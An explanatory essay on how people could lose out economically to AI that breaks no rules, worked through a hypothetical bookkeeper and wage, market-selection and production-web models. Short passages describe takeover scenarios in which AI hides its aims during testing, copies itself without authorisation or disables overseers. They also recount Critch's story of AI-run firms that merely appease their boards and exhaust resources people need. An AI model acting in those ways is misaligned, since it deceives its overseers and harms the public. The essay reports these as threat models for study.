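# How people could lose out economically to AI that keeps every rule

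## What rule-abiding AI is, and how people could lose out to it

Rule-abiding AI is AI that respects property, contracts and consent, and uses no force, theft or fraud. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI is about systems that break these rules by deceiving their operators, stealing resources or seizing control. A smaller body of work, much of it since 2025, is about whether people could lose their place in the economy even if AI systems did none of this and only worked better and more cheaply than people. New machines and rivals have pushed out old trades for centuries, and economists have usually judged the results good for society as a whole. The dispute is over whether that judgement would still hold if AI could do nearly all the work that people do.

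In a hypothetical case, Ana runs a three-person bookkeeping firm and charges $60 an hour. An AI-run firm (one in which AI makes the management decisions and does most of the work, whoever owns it) offers the same work for $5. One by one, Ana's clients let their agreements run out and do not renew, and after a year she has none left. Nobody has broken a rule. The rival has not copied her files, lied about its service or talked anyone into breaking a contract. Its price covers its costs, so the low price is not a way to drive her out before raising prices.

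### The terms, through Ana's case

A boundary, such as skin, property or a national border, separates what a person or group has the right to control from what they don't. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge describes the moral idea behind it as granting everyone a sphere, such as their body and property, that others may not violate, and then letting whatever happens happen. Ana's boundary takes in her body, her savings, her computers, the lease on her office and whatever her contracts entitle her to. Her clients' future business lies outside it because, although she has planned her life around that business, the clients may take it elsewhere. Some researchers define boundaries more strictly and formally, but the plain definition is enough for Ana's case.

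A voluntary exchange is a trade that each party accepts and could have refused. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, which accompanies a free economics textbook, includes the same idea in its definition of a market, where people transfer goods for mutual benefit, unlike in theft or taxation. Ana's sales to her clients were voluntary, and so are the clients' purchases from the rival. If the clients had not been free to leave Ana, their staying would have meant little. Ana and the rival make no exchange with each other, so no one ever has to ask for her consent.

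Suppose one of Ana's clients, a bakery, would pay at most $80 for an hour of bookkeeping, because at any higher price the owner would rather do the books herself. Suppose also that Ana will not sell an hour for less than $45, because below that she and her two colleagues would do better working for other employers. The surplus is the total gain from the trade, which is the buyer's highest acceptable price minus the seller's lowest, or $35 here. At a price of $60, the bakery gets $20 of the surplus and Ana's firm gets $15.

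Both limits come from outside options, meaning what each party gets from its best alternative to the deal. The baker's was doing the work herself on Sunday evenings, and Ana's was a job somewhere else. When the rival opens and sells the same hour of work for $5, the baker's outside option improves, and $5 becomes the most she would pay Ana. Ana's lowest price is still $45, so no price suits them both any more. The $35 surplus from their deal is gone, even though Ana made no mistakes in her bookkeeping.

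Bargaining power is the ability to get a large part of the surplus, whether through a good outside option, skill, patience or information. Ana used to have a little. If she knew that the bakery's last bookkeeper had quit just before the tax deadline, she could hold out for $70. Now that the bakery has a $5 alternative, neither skill nor patience gets her anything from this client.

### Why every trade can help both sides and still leave Ana worse off

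Finally, suppose that an hour's worth of bookkeeping costs the rival $2 to supply. The table shows how much each party gains per hour compared with a world in which the baker does her own books and Ana's people work elsewhere.

| | Ana keeps the books | The rival keeps the books | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | $20 | $75 | +$55 |
| Ana's firm | $15 | $0 | −$15 |
| Rival | $0 | $3 | +$3 |
| Total | $35 | $78 | +$43 |

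Both parties to the new trade gain from it, and the total more than doubles. The bakery could pay Ana $15 for every lost hour and still be $40 better off than before, but it has no obligation to, and customers don't ordinarily do this.

Both sides can gain from a trade even when someone has lost out, because "both sides gain" and "nobody loses" rest on different comparisons. CORE Econ defines the gains from a trade by how each party would have fared without it. That comparison leaves out everyone else, as well as how the parties themselves fared in the past. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one person and makes nobody worse off. The bakery and the rival both gain from their deal, but the rival's arrival is not a Pareto improvement, because Ana was $15 an hour better off before it.

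Ana's loss fits the usual wording for an external effect, a cost that a decision-maker imposes on others and does not take into account. But economists usually distinguish losses that reach people only through prices, which they call pecuniary, from harms like factory smoke. Smoke can leave everyone poorer than they need be, while a price cut gives buyers at least as much as it takes from the seller. In the textbook sense, a market fails when some feasible change would help one person and hurt nobody. There may be no such change in the market that ruined Ana, so it may have ruined her without failing in this sense.

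Ana's next trade can follow the same pattern. Suppose other employers have also begun to buy AI work, so the best job she can find pays half of what she used to take home and the next best pays slightly less. She voluntarily accepts the better one and gains by doing so, because her gain is now measured against the next best job rather than her old one. A long series of such trades can make someone steadily worse off, even though each is voluntary and better than the alternatives available at the time.

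The usual reassurance goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called the process that drives out firms unable to keep up "creative destruction". It is creative because failed firms release workers and equipment for new uses. For most past technologies, this is a good answer to Ana. She loses the firm but finds other work in a richer economy, perhaps after some hard years. The answer holds only if there is other work in which a person is worth hiring. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there would be such work if machines could do both her old job and the new ones.

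### How near the case is to real bookkeeping

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines, 2025 and projected 2035* projects that the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 5.6 per cent, from 1,532,400 in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5 per cent. Their median wage is $50,670, close to the $50,980 for all occupations. The edition from a year earlier, the Bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, gave 1,613,400 clerks for 2024. The starting count therefore fell by 81,000 between editions, nearly as much as the 85,600 now projected over ten years, though some of that gap may come from re-estimation. The Bureau explains that software does more of the routine entry, so fewer people can do the same work, and those who remain move towards analysis and advice.

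Accountancy firms already face some of the pressure on prices. City AM's *Accountancy firms face margin squeeze as AI disrupts compliance services* reports a survey of 500 senior decision-makers in British firms, in which 37 per cent complained of pricing pressure and 36 per cent said clients turn to AI tools first. Sixty-three per cent expected compliance work, the routine filing and checking, to be marginally profitable at best within five years. Yet most said their margins had risen over the past three years. The survey came from Ravical, a vendor with an interest in the results.

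"The same work for $5" is still an assumption. City AM's *Businesses are suffering financial losses from faulty AI advice* reports research by the accounting-software company Dext in which half of UK accountants and bookkeepers said that businesses had lost money through AI mistakes, most often misread expenses and wrong VAT claims. The respondents compete with these tools, and they were judging public chatbots used by untrained owners in late 2025, a long time ago for this technology. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to assume that the $5 work is as good as Ana's today.

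*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete directly with autonomous agents. Ana would therefore probably lose clients first to another bookkeeper who uses an assistant and charges, say, $30, rather than to a firm run entirely by AI. She can respond by buying the same assistant, but that won't help once the person in the team adds less value than they cost.

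### Two kinds of disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of where this could lead, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to work, decide and take part, and that this need would fade as AI replaced human labour and thought. They distinguish two economic outcomes.

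Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off or grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose that human income doubles from 100 to 200 while total income grows from 100 to 2,000. People can buy twice as much, but their share of total income has fallen from 100% to 10%. Ana may live better than she did as a bookkeeper, but what firms build, which research gets funded and where power lines go would depend less and less on what people like her want.

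Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs, even in a rich economy. For example, the total could still be 2,000 while human income falls to 40 and food, housing and energy for everyone cost 50. This can happen without a shortage in the usual sense if much richer buyers bid up the price of the land and energy that people also need.

Relative and absolute decline are harder to separate in practice. People who think a relative decline harmless sometimes point to the English aristocracy, which lost its dominance to industry while its members went on living comfortably. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees with that reading. In an interview with Wilbin, he noted that the aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the new wealth appearing, yet mostly failed to share in it. As far as he understood, they ended up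 a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. The example is evidence against the idea that owning the old sources of wealth brings a share of the new ones, but the aristocrats' loss was modest and far from hunger, and it doesn't show how much poorer such owners would become.

A shrinking share is also different from a permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people lose their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, the bakery gives up nothing important when it hands its bookkeeping to a machine, because it can take the work back. That would be harder if, twenty years later, nobody knew how to keep books.

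### How this differs from a takeover

In a takeover scenario, AI systems get control by force or deceit. They hide their aims during testing, copy themselves where they should not, steal money or disable those who could stop them. At some point they break a rule, and much of AI safety work tries to prevent such breaches or catch them early.

An inspector with complete access to the records of Ana's rival would find honest invoices and no violations. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could keep losing out without any coordinated grab for power, even while each AI system faithfully follows its instructions. Competition drives this, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision is slower and spends more on salaries, so it loses business to firms that don't. Making each system obey its operator would therefore leave the competitive pressure in place. It might even speed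 up the shift away from people, since owners hand more work to systems they trust.

It would still matter a great deal that AI obeyed the rules. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom No Set Gauge quotes at length, describes a liberal hope that agents with different values can share a civilisation, so long as they respect one another's boundaries and deal on mutually beneficial terms. Rule-abiding AI would meet that condition, but No Set Gauge worries that the condition does not settle who ends up with what. Under free competition, whatever behaviour is best at gaining power takes a disproportionate share of the future, and that behaviour need not be morally good. The essay adds that the winners might in time grow strong enough to violate boundaries after all, but the case against outcompetition applies even if the rules last.

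In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the serious objection that these gradual accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, although in the history of technology people have organised, fought and changed course. In a small example from bookkeeping, more than nine in ten of the accountants in Dext's research wanted public AI tools regulated or restricted for financial and tax advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect the resistance to weaken, because firms that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. Jedlička's objection doesn't change Ana's arithmetic, but it matters a great deal to whether her case becomes everyone's. Nobody has yet measured whether the resistance or the firms' influence is stronger.

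### The questions that decide the claim

Anyone judging the claim has to answer seven questions. Their order matters, because a reassuring answer to an early one makes the later ones much less urgent.

1. What would people earn? If Ana can find other work at similar pay, her story is an old one with a tolerable ending. Everything here turns on what an hour of human labour is worth when AI can do the same tasks.
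2. Which firms survive? Ana could buy the rival's technology and stay in charge. It has to be shown that customers, managers and investors would still desert firms that keep people in their decisions.
3. Who gains in bargaining? Once Ana has closed, the bakery's only alternative to the rival is Sunday evenings again. Unless other AI-run firms compete for its custom, the $5 price could climb towards $80.
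4. What does ownership secure? Retired people live well without wages. If Ana held shares in the rival, part of its $3 would be hers. Her safety would then depend on those shares keeping their value and on the AIs continuing to respect them.
5. What becomes of political influence? Governments have reasons to listen to people whose work and taxes they depend on, and Ana now supplies less of both.
6. Does anyone wrong her? The bakery owed her no renewal and the rival owed her no restraint. Either there is a wrong that consists of no single person's act, or this is a misfortune that calls for help without blame.
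7. Which protections would hold? A tax, a dividend or a rule that keeps a person in charge has a cost, and a protection that one country adopts has to withstand competition from firms in countries that adopt none.

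## Working out what human labour earns when AI can do the same work

Ana has lost her clients and needs another way to earn a living. Economists who expect her to find one often start from comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose people want two things, balanced ledgers and circuit designs. In an hour, Ana can balance one ledger or complete a tenth of a design. In one compute-hour (an hour's use of a powerful chip), an AI can balance 100 ledgers or complete 100 designs.

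| | Ledgers | Designs | Designs given up per ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of Ana's work | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One compute-hour of AI work | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as Ana at ledgers and 1,000 times as productive at designs. But the AI gives up a whole design for each ledger it makes, while Ana gives up only a tenth of one, so her comparative advantage is in ledgers. If she sells them at two ledgers per design, an hour's work gets her half a design, five times what she could have made alone. The AI's owner gets a ledger for half a design instead of a whole one.

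The principle guarantees only that both sides do better with the trade than without it. Half a design may not pay Ana's rent. If a compute-hour rents for $3, the AI can make a design for 3 cents, so even after her fivefold gain Ana earns only 1.5 cents an hour. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection, that some human labour will stay valuable in some arrangement, but we can't infer from this what wages will be, how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

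### The ceiling on the wage

Ana's terms of trade could be better than this. Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the large partner makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. Here that price is one design per ledger, which earns Ana 3 cents an hour. She can't get more, because anyone who wants a ledger balanced can have the AI do it for 3 cents.

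The general rule is

wage ≤ *a* × *p*

where *a* is the number of compute-hours an AI needs to match an hour of human work, and *p* is the price of a compute-hour. It holds whenever buyers don't care who did the work. If *a* is 0.01, the wage cannot exceed $0.03 when compute costs $3 an hour, and it reaches $2 only when compute costs $200. The median US bookkeeping clerk's pay comes to about $24 an hour for full-time work. To support that, a compute-hour would have to cost more than $2,400.

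Both numbers can change, and their product has recently fallen fast. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If bookkeeping followed that trend, an hour of AI work that costs $5 today would cost 38 cents in a year and 3 cents in two. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which are tidier than a client's receipts, so the cost of AI bookkeeping may well fall more slowly.

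### Whether compute stays scarce

The best-known case that *p* could stay high enough for people to earn a good living is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but argues that AI needs compute, which people don't, and that compute used for one job can't be used for another. In his example, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour, but she keeps her job because using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine.

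The ceiling gives the same answer. A fifth of a unit of compute could produce the doctor's $200 of medicine, but it would cost $400, because a whole unit can earn $2,000 in engineering. Suppose firms build more data centres and, once the best engineering jobs are filled, another unit of compute can earn only $500. A fifth of a unit then costs $100, and the doctor can't charge more than that for work that used to bring in up to $200.

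Smith replies that a society made rich by AI wants more of everything, including whatever AI makes, so demand for compute grows along with supply. He is right that the price of compute need not then fall to zero, however much of it there is, but his claim that its opportunity cost keeps rising without limit is harder to defend.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every job for some finite amount of compute, that compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, output grows in proportion to compute. Suppose a compute-hour, spread across everything the economy needs, makes one basket of goods. Doubling the compute-hours doubles the baskets, so demand doubles along with supply and a compute-hour still trades for one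 basket. Ana, whose hour of work is worth 0.01 of a compute-hour, therefore earns a hundredth of a basket an hour, however rich everyone else becomes.

The labour share, meanwhile, goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and as many as 10^54 for all the computers that people might eventually build. Eight billion brains, each running at 10^18 operations a second, would have less than one part in 10^26 of that computing power.

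For Smith's doctor to keep her wage, something has to stop compute from growing as fast as the demand for it. In Noahpinion's 2026 repost of the essay, Smith says his case depends on limits that apply to AI and not to people, such as restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. He adds that readers can take the essay as an argument for imposing such limits. He and Restrepo therefore disagree less about economics than about whether anything would stop firms from building more compute. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to the 2024 version, argues that Smith's model rests on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the cases it was made for. One of Smith's examples is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because there is only one of him and he has better things to do.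 The example doesn't carry over to AI, because a firm can run as many copies as it has chips for.

The scarcity of compute could still last for years. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats compute as specialised equipment that takes time to build. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Compute earns very high returns while it is scarce, which draws in investment until those returns fall to what other equipment earns. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. An agent running nonstop works about four times as many hours as someone on a 40-hour week, so the higher figure would equal roughly 700 million full-time workers if each agent worked at a human pace. The world workforce is over three billion. With efficient open models,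 though, the same chips could run billions of agents. Smith's argument is therefore a decent guide to the next few years for work that needs the best models, but not for work that cheaper models can do.

### Whether people could live on the wage

Whether 3 cents an hour is a low wage depends on what it buys. In the two-good example, it buys a whole circuit design, ten times what Ana could produce in an hour by herself. Restrepo shows more generally that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it.

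In his proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and goes on producing as they did before AI. They would earn exactly as much there as they used to. If they were earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise the economy's total output, so in a competitive market it would already have happened. Workers as a whole therefore can't be earning less than they did before AI.

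Korinek and Suh seem to contradict this, since in their model wages collapse once machines can do everything. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank these by how much compute a machine needs for each. Both people and machines can do the tasks below a frontier that moves up the ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement one another, so having more of one makes the others more valuable. Early automation therefore raises wages, because machines supply plenty of the automated tasks and firms need people for the rest. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks that remain, where each extra worker adds less, and wages fall.

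Labour stops earning more than machines once the automated fraction of tasks passes *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Some people then go back to tasks that machines also do, and earn what a machine would. In one of the paper's examples there is ten times as much capital as labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent. Pay starts to fall sharply earlier, when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and drops by some 85 per cent. So wages can collapse while there are still tasks that no machine can do.

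After that fall, the wage is the same as it would be with no automation. This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Restrepo, who starts from an economy with no compute. Workers could end up no worse off than in a world that never had computers, but far worse off than they were a few years earlier. His result also concerns workers as a group. A specialist whose last protected task goes to AI loses the premium they earned when only specialists could do it.

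Wages depend largely on whether people build capital faster than they automate tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages and output both grow at roughly 2 per cent a year if one per cent of the remaining tasks is automated each year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a fourth run, a quick burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, and wages crash but start to recover around year nine, after investment has made labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts. If AI also speeds up research, productivity in their model can rise fast enough to raise wages again after they collapse, although labour's share of output keeps shrinking.

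All this assumes that doubling the machines and the workers doubles output. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) drops that assumption and reaches a much bleaker result. Its model has diminishing returns, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Investors keep building machine workers until the next one earns only enough to cover its cost, which falls with the price of computers. Human workers compete with the machines, so their wages fall about as fast. If computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes, someone who earned $24 an hour when the fall began would earn 75 cents ten years later. Yet the economy would be growing at 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3.

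Why should returns diminish, if one could simply build a second copy of everything? Matthew Barnett gives the usual answer in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025): because nobody can make a second copy of the land. In his model, output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour including AI, *K* is capital, *W* is land, and the three exponents (this *a* is not the one in the wage ceiling) add up to 1. The wage is proportional to *Y*/*L*. Suppose that land's exponent is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow 100-fold, output grows 63-fold and the wage falls by 37 per cent. If both grow a million-fold, the wage falls by three quarters. The drop is much sharper if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they need. With a labour exponent of 0.6 and everything else fixed, 100 times as much labour cuts the wage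 by 84 per cent.

On these numbers, a fourfold improvement in technology would cancel the fall in wages even in the million-fold case. Barnett thinks technological progress may well outweigh the downward pressure on wages for many years, including after AGI is in wide use. He doubts that it can do so forever, since productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are his own guesses, not the results of a model.

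His argument about the floor under wages is more solid. When people were the only workers, a wage too low to feed them eventually shrank the workforce, which pushed the wage back up. With AI doing the same work, the floor becomes the cost of running the AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

Fixed resources also undermine the optimistic scenario in Korinek and Suh's model. When they add a resource that nobody can produce more of and that receives a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though there are always tasks left that only people can do. Restrepo acknowledges that his own proof has the same problem, because people in his AI-free zone would have to outbid the AI economy for things like land and energy. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would help to expand the supply of these resources.

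### Work that people want from a person

In every model so far, AI can replace a person somewhere in the work. If the person is part of what the customer is paying for, no amount of compute can replace them, so the ceiling on their wage disappears.

Restrepo doubts that there is much work like this. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and wonders who would still insist on a human. In his view, enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, so pay for such work has a limit, though a high one. He does expect people to keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of them and compute has better uses. But those jobs can't pay more than it would cost to automate them, because otherwise someone would do so.

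Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, instead predicts in *What will be scarce?* that spending and jobs will move into a "relational sector", where the human is part of the value of the good, much as 40 per cent of American workers once moved off farms and into factories and offices. Teaching, nursing and therapy are candidates. His evidence comes partly from experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that, in his work with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good when they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. In a follow-up with Graelin Mandel, AI involvement sharply reduced this premium, because people assumed that anything AI made could be made again. Exclusivity raised bids for human-made art by 44 per cent, according to a summary by Buteau.

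These results show that buyers care where things come from, but they fall far short of showing that wages would hold up. A 100 per cent premium on something that costs 3 cents adds only 3 cents. For wages to hold up, people would have to spend a steady share of their growing income on one another's work, and evidence for that has to come from spending patterns. Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?*, a set of notes on Imas's essay, cites research on how economies shift between sectors, which found that rising incomes mattered about three times as much as changing prices. Imas also argues that people never stop wanting what others can't have, because that desire depends on comparison.

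Human labour can earn good wages from a small share of output if the economy grows large enough. In Hanson's model, human labour accounts for 25 per cent of output before machine intelligence. If buyers still insisted on human service for a steady 5 per cent of output, wages would first drop to a fifth of their old level and then rise with the economy, which would double every 27 months. Leaving population growth aside, they would recover in a little over five years.

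The harder matter is whose money it would be. Say that people spend a fraction *s* of their income on human services, and that nobody else buys any. Their income is wages, *W*, plus whatever they get from investments, pensions or the state, *C*. Then *W* = *s*(*W* + *C*), which gives

*W* = *s* × *C* / (1 − *s*)

If people spend a fifth of their income this way, wages come to a quarter of *C*. If *C* is zero, so are wages, because people who only sell services to one another have nothing to trade for food or electricity from the rest of the economy. Hanson's 5 per cent of all output is therefore generous, because it requires the owners of most of that output to want human waiters and teachers, and an AI-run firm that reinvests its earnings has little use for either.

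The custom of reserving some work for humans might not last, either. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. But they also suggest that support for keeping these jobs human might erode. If AI judges turned out to be demonstrably fairer, it would be hard to justify leaving defendants to biased human judges, and a robot priest might become impossible to tell from a person. In their model, a government could also keep wages growing by deliberately holding back automation. This reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had.

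The work would also be spread unevenly. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* observes that people would get relational jobs through relationships, which favours those who already know the right people. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled can earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine would earn.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still predict that most people would be much better off, because wages are only one source of income. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the optimistic part of that forecast, which is about *C*. If Ana took up teaching the piano, her fees would come out of whatever her pupils' parents owned or received from the state.

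## Tracing how customers, managers and investors shift business to AI-run firms

Ana could buy the same AI her rival uses and have a person check its work before it goes to clients, instead of closing her firm and teaching the piano. Whether that saves the firm depends on how much the check costs and how much damage it prevents.

Suppose Ana's AI, like the rival's, does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, and a clerk paid $24 an hour spends six minutes checking it. The check costs $2.40, which brings Ana's cost to $4.40. If both firms charge $5, Ana makes 60 cents and the rival makes $3. If the rival then cuts its price to $4, the bakery can save a dollar an hour by switching. If Ana matches that price, she loses 40 cents on every hour she sells, while the rival still makes $2.

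Suppose one hour of AI work in 50 contains a mistake that costs the client $200, and the clerk's check catches three quarters of these mistakes. The check then prevents an average of $3 of losses per hour and costs $2.40, so a well-informed client would pay Ana extra for it. If the AI improves until only one hour in 100 contains such a mistake, the check prevents $1.50 of losses and still costs $2.40. Once mistakes are rarer than about one in 62 hours, Ana's clients would be paying more for the check than it is worth to them, even if she values human judgement as much as ever.

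Checking AI recommendations also takes time, and a manager in a larger firm can approve only as many as she can read. To keep up with faster competitors, she will probably stop checking small decisions, and later routine ones.

An investor who compares the two bookkeeping firms at the $5 price sees a margin of 60 per cent at the rival and 12 per cent at Ana's. She funds the rival, which uses the money to open in the next city. She may well manage a pension fund, possibly Ana's own. Ana's firm ends up short of clients and capital, even though everyone involved made a sensible choice.

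### What market selection favours

Market selection is the process by which firms that earn and reinvest more gain market share, whether or not anyone intends it. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm needn't aim for the highest possible profit or know how to reach it, because firms that make money survive and the others disappear. Some survivors plan well, some copy a successful neighbour and some are lucky. Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that a business will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to fit the pursuit of maximum returns, and will otherwise need outside money to survive.

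On this view, business can shift to AI-run firms without any owner wanting human managers gone. Some firms will hand decisions to AI out of conviction and others because a manager happened to retire, and they will grow if that earns them more. If firms that keep people in charge earn more, those firms will grow instead.

Selection also depends on what owners do with their profits. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed this in 2006, in a model of investors who share a bounded total of resources. They started with complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible outcome. There, only patience and the accuracy of an investor's beliefs decide whether she keeps a share of the wealth in the long run. In the simplest case, each investor has a survival index,

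ln *β* − *I*

where *β* is how much she values consumption next year relative to consumption now, and *I* measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. An investor with a lower index than someone else's ends up with a vanishing share.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Mia knows this, so her *I* is zero, and with a *β* of 0.95 her index is −0.051. Tom wrongly puts the chance of a good year at 60 per cent, which makes his *I* 0.020. But he is more patient, with a *β* of 0.98, so his index is higher, at −0.041, and he ends up with almost everything despite his error.

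Blume and Easley found that even this rule can fail in incomplete markets, which real markets are, and that people with worse beliefs may survive at the expense of people with better ones. A firm's survival is therefore weak evidence that it serves anyone well. By the same logic, an AI-run firm whose owners take no money out could overtake a better firm that pays its owners a living, so this is little comfort to Ana.

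### How fast the shares would move

Suppose an AI-run firm has 1 per cent of a market, and its sales grow by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 5 per cent. The ratio of its sales to theirs starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.20/1.05 each year. It has half the market when

(1/99) × (1.20/1.05)^*t* = 1

so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34 years. If the firm grows by 60 per cent a year, it gets there in about 11.

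By year 34 the other firms' sales have risen more than fivefold, so they have lost market share but not sales. The bookkeeping market is unlikely to grow that fast. In a market that stays the same size, an AI-run firm growing by 20 per cent a year reaches half of all sales in about 21 years, and every sale it gains is one that another firm loses.

These calculations leave out managers who change their minds. The last row of the table shows the original case if 5 per cent of the remaining human-run business also switched to AI management each year.

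| Years until AI-run firms hold | 10% of the market | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% growth against 5% | 18 | 34 | 51 |
| 60% growth against 5% | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 20% against 5%, with 5% of the rest switching each year | 2 | 8 | 19 |

A modest rate of switching brings the halfway point forward by 26 years, which is a bigger change than tripling the growth rate makes. If anything like this happens, most of the early shift will come from existing firms that delegate to AI, and few of them will look like new competitors. None of these rates is a forecast, and a firm's growth usually slows as it gets bigger.

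### Customers who want a person

Some customers would pay more to deal with a person, which could slow or limit the shift. If a fifth of buyers always insisted on a human-run firm, AI-run firms could never serve more than 80 per cent of buyers. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Purchases fell by about 80 per cent when it identified itself at the start. Noah Castelo and colleagues reported in the same year that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks that seem objective. Customers may therefore be more willing to trust AI with bookkeeping, which is a fairly objective task.

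Both studies predate today's AI, and customers have since had years to get used to it. Still, the sales experiment suggests that an AI-run firm that is open about what it is could lose customers that a less open one would keep. That would give human-run firms some protection as long as the AI obeys the rules.

That protection covers the staff customers meet better than it covers those in charge. Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an AI agent called Luna, has human attendants. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers, restocking shelves and making the place feel human, while Luna does the hiring, pricing and buying. A shopper who prefers dealing with people may be happy there. Similarly, the bakery might insist on a friendly voice on the phone without asking who sets the prices.

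### The production web and its shareholders

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines tech companies selling software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff, and firms that don't automate fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their workers, giving them very generous retirement packages, and sell people a wealth of cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawsuits fail because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Eventually the companies use up things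 that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The blogger Scott Alexander described an earlier version of the idea in "Ascended Economy" (2016). Critch credits him with the term, which means a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or decline in importance. Competitive pressure to produce drives them all to the same ending. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others and it hardly matters who is in front. If he is right, correcting or shutting down one company's AI would change little, and the remedy would have to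 include reducing the competitive pressure.

The end of the story doesn't fit the definition of rule-abiding AI used here, because using up the air people breathe violates their boundaries by almost any standard. The earlier steps break no obvious rule, and they are the ones relevant to Ana.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their operators intend, objected in the comments that Critch had skipped a step. A firm whose AI served its owners would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as any other. It would then make large profits, and Christiano saw no reason why these would stop reaching the shareholders. If they did stop, he argued, the AI must have been misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the solution would be to fix it. He also thought firms could serve human ends while growing only very slightly less, even over cosmological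 time.

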